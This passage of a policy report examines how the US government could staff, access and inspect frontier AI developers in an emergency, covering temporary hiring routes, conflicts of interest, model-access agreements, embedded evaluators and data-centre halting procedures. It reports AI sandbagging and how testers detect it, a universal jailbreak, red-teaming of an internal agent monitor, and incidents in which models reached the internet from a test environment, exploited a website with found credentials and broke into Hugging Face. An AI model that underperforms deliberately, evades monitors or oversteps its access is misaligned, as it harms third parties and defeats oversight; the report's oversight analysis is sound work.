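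The "critical hiring need" route avoids that problem because it lets an agency add people to work it already does. However, nobody can serve under it for more than 60 days in any 12 months, which is long enough for a test and an inspection but not for supervising a long halt. The route is one of the hiring exceptions known as Schedule A. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is in charge of federal hiring policy, can add to these exceptions without asking Congress, so it could create one specifically for AI emergencies.

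A long halt would require many inspectors. Suppose officials want six on duty at all hours while a training run stays paused for six months. With three shifts a day for 182 days, they would have to fill 3,276 individual shifts. If each inspector worked all 60 days allowed, the government would need at least 55 people. It would need 26 if each worked 130 days, the most an agency may expect of a "special government employee", a temporary official subject to somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. Even 26 is more than CAISI's entire staff in 2025.

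Contracts can supply experts in larger numbers. Agencies may skip full competition when a need is unusually urgent. They can also sometimes redirect existing contracts, but the large government-wide technology contract that the study examined mostly covers modernising ordinary computer systems. The researchers preferred to combine new standing contracts, of the kind the Federal Emergency Management Agency has long used for disasters, with zero-hour retainers for individual experts. More flexible contracts, called other transaction agreements, helped in the response to COVID-19. But they are mainly for research and prototypes, and Congress has not given the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, the authority to sign them.

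Contractors may gather and analyse evidence and recommend a halt, but they may not order one or direct federal employees. The agency must also have enough in-house expertise to evaluate their advice and formulate alternatives, so that officials don't simply approve whatever contractors propose. Contractors can increase the output of a good permanent team, but an agency without such a team could not lawfully rely on them for its most important decisions.

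The National AI Reserve Corps, the study's most ambitious proposal, would be a pool of cleared experts from companies, universities and nonprofits who serve as special government employees for short periods. They would train together regularly and receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Job protection matters because employers may resist lending their best security staff during a crisis, when they need those people themselves. The study considers the corps the only one of its six recommendations that might come close to filling the gap by itself, and suggests housing it in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or CAISI's parent institute.

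### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The US government has started to build something similar. In Section 5 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the director of OPM 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. OPM could meet this deadline without enrolling anyone. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), described the future members as "top non-governmental experts". A legal analysis on Mondaq noted that the memorandum did not explain how the government would create the reserve.

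At the start of December, about two months after the deadline, OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website and then took it down. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots and first reported it. An OPM spokesperson told the Sun that staff had published the draft in error. The details here deserve some caution because they come from Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026), a summary of the Sun's report whose author says he may have used AI to prepare it.

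According to Dagens, the draft sought private-sector technologists who would keep their jobs and be on call to advise the Defense Department in emergencies. Applicants had to be American citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold those clearances when they apply, the reserve would avoid the longest delay in the process, but it would probably exclude many engineers at frontier companies who have never needed one. Members would likely serve as special government employees and would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working with federal ethics officials on the conflict-of-interest rules.

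As drafted, the reserve is a panel of advisers. They could give officials valuable help in interpreting a test result, but the published details don't suggest that they would enter a data centre or check a company's logs. The details also don't mention the job protection and joint training that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought a reserve should have. The page was a draft, so those features may still be added. Six months after the memorandum, however, the reserve's recruitment material was still being written.

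Earlier attempts to create a reserve give little reason for confidence. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended a National Reserve Digital Corps whose members would work for the government for at least 38 days a year. Members of Congress introduced bills for a similar corps in 2021 and 2023, but neither became law. The Washington Examiner's *Will Trump's AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?* discusses the mobilisation of technical talent after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, which included educating a new generation of specialists. A reserve is more modest because its members already have the skills, and the new reserve has the advantage of a presidential order.

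Reservists also need permanent staff to receive them. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists told the Sun that the government needs more than a "band aid" of temporary advisers. Dagens reports that more than a thousand employees have left the main federal cybersecurity agency under the current administration. Some of them would have known which systems reservists should check first.

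### What the nuclear emergency team has that AI lacks

The US Nuclear Emergency Support Team is a standby force that works. It searches for nuclear and radiological devices and helps to make them safe. The government created it in the mid-1970s, after an extortionist claimed to have hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston. Many of its members are scientists and engineers with regular jobs at the national laboratories. They already hold clearances, train together with specialised equipment and deploy at short notice, including as a precaution at major public events.

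The proposed reserve corps resembles that arrangement, but an AI reserve drawn from frontier companies would lack its independence. American nuclear weapons experts work mainly in laboratories that the government owns and funds, so when the team deploys, its members' employer has no commercial interest in what they find, and no competitor gains from the findings.

The team regularly deploys to events where it expects to find nothing, so its members practise under realistic conditions and its equipment gets used. An AI reserve that waited for its first real emergency would lack comparable experience. Its members could gain some by joining CAISI's ordinary evaluations for a week or two each year, which would also keep their knowledge of the test software current.

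### When the experts work for the company under scrutiny

A frontier developer's own engineers understand its systems best, so officials will need them as guides in an emergency there. For instance, the developer may use its own labels for training jobs, and an outsider could spend days working out what an insider could explain in ten minutes. But the purpose of an inspection is to check the company's account, and its engineers have salaries, colleagues and probably a lot of stock at stake.

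Engineers from rival companies have the necessary skills and fewer loyalties to the developer, but they may benefit if the developer has to stop, and they would see a competitor's most valuable secrets. OPM's draft bars reservists from advising on matters tied to their own employers, which does not obviously exclude rivals' engineers. Federal criminal law might exclude them if a halt would have a direct and predictable effect on their employer's finances, but a legal dispute over that effect could easily outlast the emergency.

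A reserve that recruits mainly from frontier AI companies will lose many of its available experts when one of those companies is under investigation. In a hypothetical reserve of 100 people, 30 work for the developer under investigation, 45 for its competitors, and 25 for universities, nonprofits and federal research centres. Excluding the developer's staff leaves 70 people. If ethics officials also exclude competitors' staff, 25 remain, and if 60 per cent of those can leave their jobs that week, the government has 15.

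The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that short appointments give people fewer opportunities to act on a conflict of interest. That argument is reasonable for someone who spends three weeks tracing a cyberattack, but less reassuring when the job ends in a single decision worth a great deal of money. An engineer with $2 million in unvested stock would lose $100,000 if a halt cut the share price by 5 per cent, about 16 times what the government would pay her for two weeks at the top expert rate. Most people in that position would probably try to be honest, but the company's critics and any court reviewing the order would still have good reason to ask about the stock.

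The current administration has been fairly relaxed about such ties. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, which aims to place an initial group of about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years, some on leave from private companies (Defense One, *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force' aims to*, 2025). Recruits from participating companies can return to their old jobs afterwards. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, said his first question about any such programme was what rules guard against conflicts of interest (Nextgov, *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, 2025).

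The Justice Department allowed recruits on leave from companies to keep their unvested company stock, Briefly's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, objected that such recruits may still be beholden to an outside employer. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, would not rule out conflicts of interest, Rogelberg reported in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (2026).

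There is a case for letting Tech Force staff keep their stock. If the government required everyone to give it up, it would get very few people from frontier AI companies, and the holdings hardly matter for most Tech Force work, such as modernising an agency's software. The same terms would be much harder to defend for someone deciding whether a developer's account of its training runs is true.

Personal conflict-of-interest laws mostly do not apply to contractors' employees, so an agency could lawfully use a contract to bring in an engineer whose large shareholding would rule out a direct appointment. The rules on contractors concern the organisation, for example whether a firm could use its access to win later contracts unfairly. An agency in a hurry might find contracting convenient, but officials should be wary of using it to get around the personal rules, because the engineer's financial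 interest would be the same either way.

Disclosure would help somewhat. *H.R. 2894* (2025), which Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced in the U.S. House that April, would create a database of special government employees and tighten their conflict-of-interest and financial disclosure rules. According to the bill's findings, some of these employees have had substantial conflicts because of their outside businesses. If a reserve collected full financial disclosures when members joined, ethics officials could at least sort the disclosures by company in an afternoon.

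Joint work between industry and government causes less trouble when everyone wants the same outcome. The White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse brings together engineers from both to rank and fix software vulnerabilities (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026), and banks, software companies and the Pentagon all benefit from the repairs. In many AI emergencies, including a theft of model weights, the developer's interests would also be close to the government's, and its engineers could do much of the work. Problems would arise mostly in on-site verification and ordered halts, where the developer may want the inspection to fail.

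For those cases, it makes sense to separate explanation from judgement. The developer's engineers can show inspectors how the cluster works, and people with no stake in any frontier company can then check whether the explanation matches the records. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends "ethical walls", which keep experts with conflicts of interest away from certain information and decisions. These are much easier to design before anyone knows which company's experts they will exclude.

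The people doing the checking would have to come from the permanent teams, nonprofit evaluators and federally funded centres such as MITRE and RAND, which already have many cleared staff. Cluster engineers are the hardest to find outside industry, but the national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and one of the study's interviewees thought the laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realise. Their engineers would also have no conflict of interest from owning the developer's stock. However, they would need to practise on frontier companies' own systems, which the companies would have to allow.

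## Agreements that give governments access to developers' models

In both the United States and Britain, officials need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and access agreements vary widely. Some testers use the same interface as paying customers, while others can retrain a model or study its inner workings.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

Outside evaluators often have limited time, information and access to the model, which can make their results less reliable, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so Charnock and colleagues proposed a common scale. Its top level, "white-box" access, includes the model's inner workings. The table below divides access more finely.

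| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The same questions and answers as a customer | Whether the safeguards hold, and some of what the model can do |
| Reduced-safeguard model | A version that refuses little or nothing | Abilities that refusals would hide, such as writing attack software |
| Reasoning traces | The working text a model produces before it answers | How it seems to reach an answer, and sometimes whether it recognises a test |
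| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | What others could bring out with modest effort |
| Weights | The model's numbers and its internal activity as it runs | Whether its internal activity matches its stated reasoning |
| Company records and staff | Logs, code, training data and interviews | How the company uses the model and how much it speeds up research |

Passing a test proves that a model can do the task, but failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, the tester may have given it poor instructions, or the model may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging.

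Fine-tuning helps to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of research problems, and testers then train it briefly on a few dozen worked solutions to other problems. If its score jumps to 70 per cent, it probably had most of the skill already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it that much. Reasoning traces can expose sandbagging more directly if the model writes that it intends to fail. But the written reasoning may omit whatever determined the answer, so a trace with no such statement is only weak evidence that the model tried its best.

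Government testers can work with a model's weights on the developer's machines, or the developer can give the government a copy. If the government has its own copy, the developer can't watch the tests or cut them short, but thieves have one more place to steal the weights from. In most emergencies, working on the developer's machines would probably be good enough and quicker to arrange.

### The American agreements

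The first American access agreements were memorandums that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The institute was to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Sixteen companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, but those did not include government review of models.

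The agreements continued after a change of president. By May 2026 both companies had renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that month. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not listed as a participant, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part.

CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations, or roughly two a month if they began with the 2024 agreements. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The provision for classified testing should let intelligence specialists use secret material to judge a model's answers.

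Such cooperation can be fast. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let attackers get past the system's protections and impersonate users. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the reports, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. However, both sides wanted the vulnerabilities fixed, and OpenAI lost nothing by fixing them.

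### The voluntary framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second route for access. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, which depends on a classified threshold of cyber capability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Officials cannot use the order to create a mandatory licence for new models.

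Press reports often describe this as access 30 days before release, but a developer may share a model with selected partners well before the public gets it. The government would then get access earlier than those reports suggest. However, 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would also satisfy the wording.

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that the administration had decided to give the details only to participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White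 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

People with quite different politics criticized the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders could not learn which companies the framework covers, how the government judges models or who the trusted partners are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for published criteria for choosing those partners. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not briefed might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms.

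There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to answer them. The case for keeping response times or contact arrangements secret is weaker, because the people who need them in an emergency may include a small developer that missed the briefings or a data-centre operator that has never dealt with CAISI.

### British access and who tests first

UK AISI's access is voluntary too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign such agreements. For tests of biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave the British team its internal policy documents, the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and models with some protections removed. The two sides met weekly, and according to TMCnet the work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Testers who already meet a company's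 engineers every week would have a considerable head start in a crisis.

Testing of GPT-5.5 showed the limits of these agreements. In six hours of expert testing, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of whether the fix worked. A government checking whether a developer had secured a dangerous internal model could face the same problem, with much more at stake.

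In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked developers to let it test new models before Britain does. Two years earlier, UK AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and passed its results to the American institute under an agreement between the two. The executive order would also put the American testing period before British access if UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners". But the order does not define the term, and Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify.

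The order of testing matters most when time is short. Suppose a model is ready for testing 35 days before its release. If the American and British governments test it at the same time, each can have all 35 days. If the Americans take their full 30 days first, the British have five days left.

Testing in parallel also provides a backup. If two teams each independently had an 80 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability in the first week, the chance that at least one would find it would be 96 per cent. The US government may have good reasons to want access first, since most of the developers are American and a model's hacking skills could threaten US classified systems. But it could make an exception for emergencies, when a second assessment is particularly valuable.

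### Models that never reach release

Most of these arrangements centre on release, so the developer in the made-up case could keep using its model internally for months without reaching the 30-day period in the executive order. The order allows a developer to ask about a model under development but does not require it to.

The framework's subject matter is also narrow. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. CAISI's own evaluations also cover biological and chemical weapons. Its agreements provide for "other research", which could include automated AI research, but CAISI has not announced a commitment to test for it.

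The focus on cyber capability may still give officials access to models that can do excellent AI research. Such models are probably also very good programmers, and many would pass the cyber threshold. But officials might test only how well these models hack, and so not learn how much they are speeding up the company's research.

Tests of the model alone cannot answer that second question. Suppose two companies have identical models, and one uses 100 copies for its research while the other uses 100,000. The test results would be the same, but the second company might be progressing much faster. To see the difference, officials need records of how the company uses its computing power and interviews with the researchers who work alongside the copies.

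Some developers have already given that kind of information to a private organisation. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Developers can therefore give outsiders access to internal models before release when they choose to.

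METR (2026) also reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially at an earlier stage. In November METR published a review of the corresponding section in Anthropic's August report.

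METR's criticism is a good reason for governments to seek underlying records as well as company summaries. Officials who had only Anthropic's conclusion could not have seen how weak the survey was.

### What an emergency agreement would need

An emergency agreement has to settle in advance many details that an agreement for routine testing can leave to negotiation, because in routine testing both sides have weeks to work them out. The table sets out seven clauses, with suggested numbers, and compares them with the terms that were public in late 2026.

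| Clause | What it could provide | Public terms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access begins on a written government request that cites evidence, or when research automation passes an agreed level | Partly: the order has a classified cyber threshold and a period linked to planned release |
| Response time | A reply within 4 hours and working access within 48 | None: the 30 days limit how long access lasts before partner release, with no deadline for granting it |
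| Internal models | Access to any model in use at the company, including those it will never release | Partly: CAISI tests unreleased models, and developers may ask about models under development |
| Named contacts | Two people on each side whom the other can reach at any hour | Partly: CAISI is the industry's main contact, but no emergency rota is public |
| Confidentiality | Rules on who sees the results and when officials may warn other agencies or allies | Partly: the order lists the subjects, but the detailed rules are unpublished |
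| Liability | An agreed division of costs if a model causes damage or leaks during a test | None |
| Withdrawal | Several months' notice, and no withdrawal during an emergency | None |

The signed agreements may include some of the missing clauses even though the announcements don't mention them. Unpublished clauses would help the parties, but they would not reassure allies or rival developers who need to know that the government can act.

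The clause that sets when access begins is probably the hardest to write. If the developer decides, the clause amounts to a promise to report, and a company that wanted to hide its progress would not use it. If a government request is enough, officials could demand access for trivial or political reasons. A sensible compromise would let either side start the process, but require the government to give its reasons in writing and limit the first round of access to a few days.

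Access agreements need to cover liability because tests can harm third parties. OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error let one of its models reach the internet from an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The model apparently exploited a basic security flaw in a third party's website, and it also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular paused the evaluations. A developer giving a government laboratory a reduced-safeguard model would want to know beforehand who would compensate the victim of a similar incident. If the agreement left that open, lawyers could easily spend the first days of an emergency on it.

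### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the pledge. These evaluators could help in an emergency because they would already know the company's systems when a warning arrived.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

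- internal controls on its models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord may make companies safer, but it gives officials no access to models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. For now, the reports go to each company's board. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

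Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge than OpenAI has. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

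Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, work on narrow questions and need approval to publish.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for that work directly and already has a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture would struggle to meet.

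On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements that let four organisations see some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training). Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

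The agreements restrict assessors considerably. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff they speak to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critique by the blogger thezvi, adds that assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Thezvi welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible groups, which seems fair, but they fall well short of what Altman promised.

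Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the made-up case, if an engineer told Apollo that a new model had made research ten times faster, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing the claim. It could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

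Time is another constraint. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A longer exercise went better. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

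METR's team at Anthropic is probably the closest existing equivalent to a standing inspection team at a frontier developer. Its members already have access and know whom to ask, so they could begin work within hours. But they do not work for the government, and the reported terms concern what they may publish, and publishing is a slow way to warn officials. Developers could make embedded evaluators much more useful to officials by adding a clause that lets the evaluators brief CAISI or UK AISI immediately when they find evidence of a serious danger.

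Such a clause may make staff speak less freely to evaluators, since the evaluators can call the government. Limiting the clause to a short list of emergencies would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Developers' caution and the case for voluntary access

Developers have sound reasons to limit access, since the details that reveal how dangerous a model is, such as its training methods and computing power, are often also their most valuable secrets. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

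Companies may also worry about who else will read the results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at CAISI, by then called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. A developer that had shared secrets with CAISSI, a technical body in the Commerce Department, might wonder whether political staff would see them too. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed that month partly over the Hugging Face incident, gives companies another reason for caution, because an evaluator's notes could become evidence in court.

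Developers can also use these reasons as excuses. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. Outsiders have difficulty judging whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation. METR's right to challenge redactions in public is a reasonable safeguard for publications. In an emergency, government officials with the right clearances should be able to see the unredacted version.

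The best argument for voluntary access is that willing developers can provide more than a law is likely to specify. Developers have cooperated by providing reduced-safeguard models, weekly meetings and help from engineers. A company that opposes a legal demand can do only what its wording requires. Companies also benefit from outside testing, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says protects against blind spots. Agreements are also easier to update than statutes, which matters because the most useful kind of access may change with each generation of models.

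Voluntary access lets the developer control when outsiders examine a model and in how much depth. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This is sensible for improving a product, but it works badly when the government suspects that the developer's own account is wrong, because the developer then chooses what the investigators see.

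A developer can voluntarily sign a binding contract, which gives governments an option besides goodwill and regulation. For example, it could agree today to give officials access within 48 hours of a future trigger. Governments would have to offer something in return, perhaps liability protection or firm limits on how the results are used. If a company refused, governments would at least know its position before an emergency. Compulsory powers would still matter for developers that never sign or that break their agreements.

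### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's relations with the US government in 2026 partly test whether voluntary cooperation survives a serious conflict. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month phase-out of its tools across government. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware.

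Anthropic kept cooperating with the government on testing despite a public fight with one department and a damaging order from another. It had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI by May. In June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models. Anthropic still gave the White House comments on the draft testing framework that summer, and in September Amodei signed the accord alongside Trump.

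This is encouraging, but the dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, and CAISI's tests posed little threat to the company's position. Continued testing may even have helped the company by showing that it was willing to work with the government on safety. Anthropic also had obvious reasons to avoid another dispute with an administration that could restrict its sales.

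An emergency over automated research would change those incentives. The test could lead to a halt that made the developer lose its lead over competitors, and engineers who helped the testers would be helping to gather evidence against their own project. The developer might still cooperate, especially if it was frightened by what its model could do. But it could also ask for another week to discuss the terms, and no published clause would prevent the delay.

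## Data-centre access and the legal orders behind it

A developer can hand over its model within a day without revealing anything about the machines training its next one. Those machines may be in another company's building, hundreds of miles from the developer's offices. To inspect them, officials have to deal with landlords, cloud companies and electricity suppliers, some of which are probably unfamiliar with CAISI.

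### Who controls the machines

In a common arrangement, one company owns the building and runs its power and cooling, a cloud provider owns the chips, and the developer rents them. Each company can see and stop different things.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier | The power that the whole site draws | Power to the site |
| Data-centre operator | Power and heat in each hall, and who enters | Power or cooling for a hall or a row of machines |
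| Cloud provider | Which customer has which chips, how busy they are and how much data moves between them | One customer's machines |
| Developer | The code, purpose and results of each job | A single job |

The companies furthest from the developer know least about its work and have the least precise ways to stop it. An electricity supplier could end a training run in seconds by cutting power to the data centre, but that would also shut down the systems of any bank or hospital sharing the building. The developer could stop the run without disrupting other customers, but it is the company under investigation. The cloud provider is therefore often the most useful contact, because it can identify the developer's machines and keeps its own records of their use.

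Officials need a register of these companies before an emergency. For each large site, it should list the owner, operator, cloud provider and main tenants, the number and type of chips, the engineers who can stop a job remotely, and two people whom officials can reach at any hour. Satellite images and planning documents can show where a large data centre is, but rarely who is currently renting it.

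The United States briefly required companies to report some of this information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered the location and computing power of very large clusters, as well as the training activities, safety-test results and model weights that Lawfare mentions. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

The data-centre security work under NSPM-11 may help rebuild the contacts. Horizon suggests that the National Security Agency could take part in joint attack exercises and help vet staff. But the work is meant to protect companies from thieves, and a company that shared its floor plans for that purpose might object if inspectors later used them to check its own conduct.

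### What logs and meters show

Power readings are the hardest records for a developer to fake, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts. If the developer stops everything, the reading might fall to 30 megawatts. If it stops one training run and gives the chips to other researchers, as OpenAI's staff largely did in August, power use will barely change. A high reading can therefore disprove a claim that the whole cluster is idle, but it can't show whether a particular run has stopped.

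Inspectors can learn more from network traffic. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work in step, so their traffic and power use tend to rise and fall together. Thousands of AI agents doing research would produce a much less regular pattern, which might resemble ordinary customer use. In the made-up case, inspectors who looked only for a training run could miss the activity that worried them.

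The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, records who started each job, when, and on how many chips. But the developer writes the job names, which could mislead inspectors. Inspectors can partly get around this by comparing the developer's total chip use with the cloud provider's. The cluster above provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the developer's logs account for 1.9 million and the cloud provider's records show every chip busy, the missing 500,000 chip-hours equal almost 21,000 chips running all day. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as badly kept logs, but inspectors would know to ask about it.

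### How to stop a job without breaking anything

Training jobs save checkpoints at intervals because hardware failures interrupt long runs. An engineer can therefore save a last checkpoint and end the job with very little work lost. The engineer must also switch off any automatic restart, cancel copies waiting in the queue and withdraw the digital keys that would let someone launch the job elsewhere. Cooling and storage stay on to protect the equipment and keep the logs for inspectors.

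Cutting the power would be quicker, but it could corrupt stored data and interrupt service to other customers, and a sudden 100-megawatt drop in demand can disturb the local grid. Cutting power makes sense only as a last resort, for instance if nobody who controls the software will cooperate.

If the AI system under suspicion helps to run the cluster, officials should telephone the request to a named engineer rather than send it through a company chat or ticketing tool that the system can read. The engineer should have a way to stop jobs without the system's help.

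### An agreement with a cloud provider

A prepared arrangement could work as follows. The times are suggestions.

1. The government, the cloud provider and the developer sign an agreement. The developer consents in advance to the provider sharing usage records and suspending jobs after a valid request.
2. The provider supplies its part of the register. The government names the officials who may make requests, and both sides test the telephone numbers every three months.
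3. When a warning arrives, an official calls the provider's duty engineer, who confirms the request by calling back on a number already on file. Within an hour, the provider stops the deletion of any relevant logs.
4. Within 24 hours, the provider sends usage records for the developer's account at all its sites, and inspectors compare them with the developer's own.
5. If officials order a halt, engineers from both companies save a checkpoint and end the job within four hours, while an inspector watches.
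6. The provider limits the developer's account so that similar work cannot start at another of its sites. It reports usage daily until officials lift the order in writing.

The developer's consent matters because US law generally forbids cloud providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. The law makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but a provider's lawyers could spend days deciding whether faster AI research qualifies.

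The agreement also needs to specify beforehand who pays for idle chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the cluster above costs $7.2 million a day, or about $100 million over a fortnight. Without that term, the provider has a good reason to wait for a court to decide.

The provider may not be neutral either. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. Inspectors should treat a provider's records as a useful second account and check them against the meters where they can. Inspectors also need the same agreement with every provider the developer uses, or the developer can move the work to a provider without one.

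### When the developer owns the site, or the site is abroad

A developer that owns its data centre controls almost every record of what happens there, and the electricity supplier may be the only outside source of evidence. The government would have to make its agreement with the developer itself and rely more on on-site inspectors. As a partial remedy, the developer could copy its scheduler logs every day to a store that it cannot alter and that officials could open only after a trigger.

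If the developer refuses entry, American inspectors will usually need a warrant. The Supreme Court decided in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace-safety inspectors needed one when an owner objected. It recognised exceptions for closely regulated industries, but AI development is probably not one of them. Inspectors also need a statute that authorises the inspection, and the statutes that might cover AI developers provide weak authority.

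US officials cannot enter a data centre in another country, such as Norway, without that country's consent. They can act through an American cloud provider, whose engineers may be able to stop the computing job from the United States. A 2018 law also lets US courts demand data that American providers store abroad. Most of these tools do not work on a provider with no American business. For those sites, the US government would need an arrangement with the host country, whose officials would make the request.

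### The Defense Production Act

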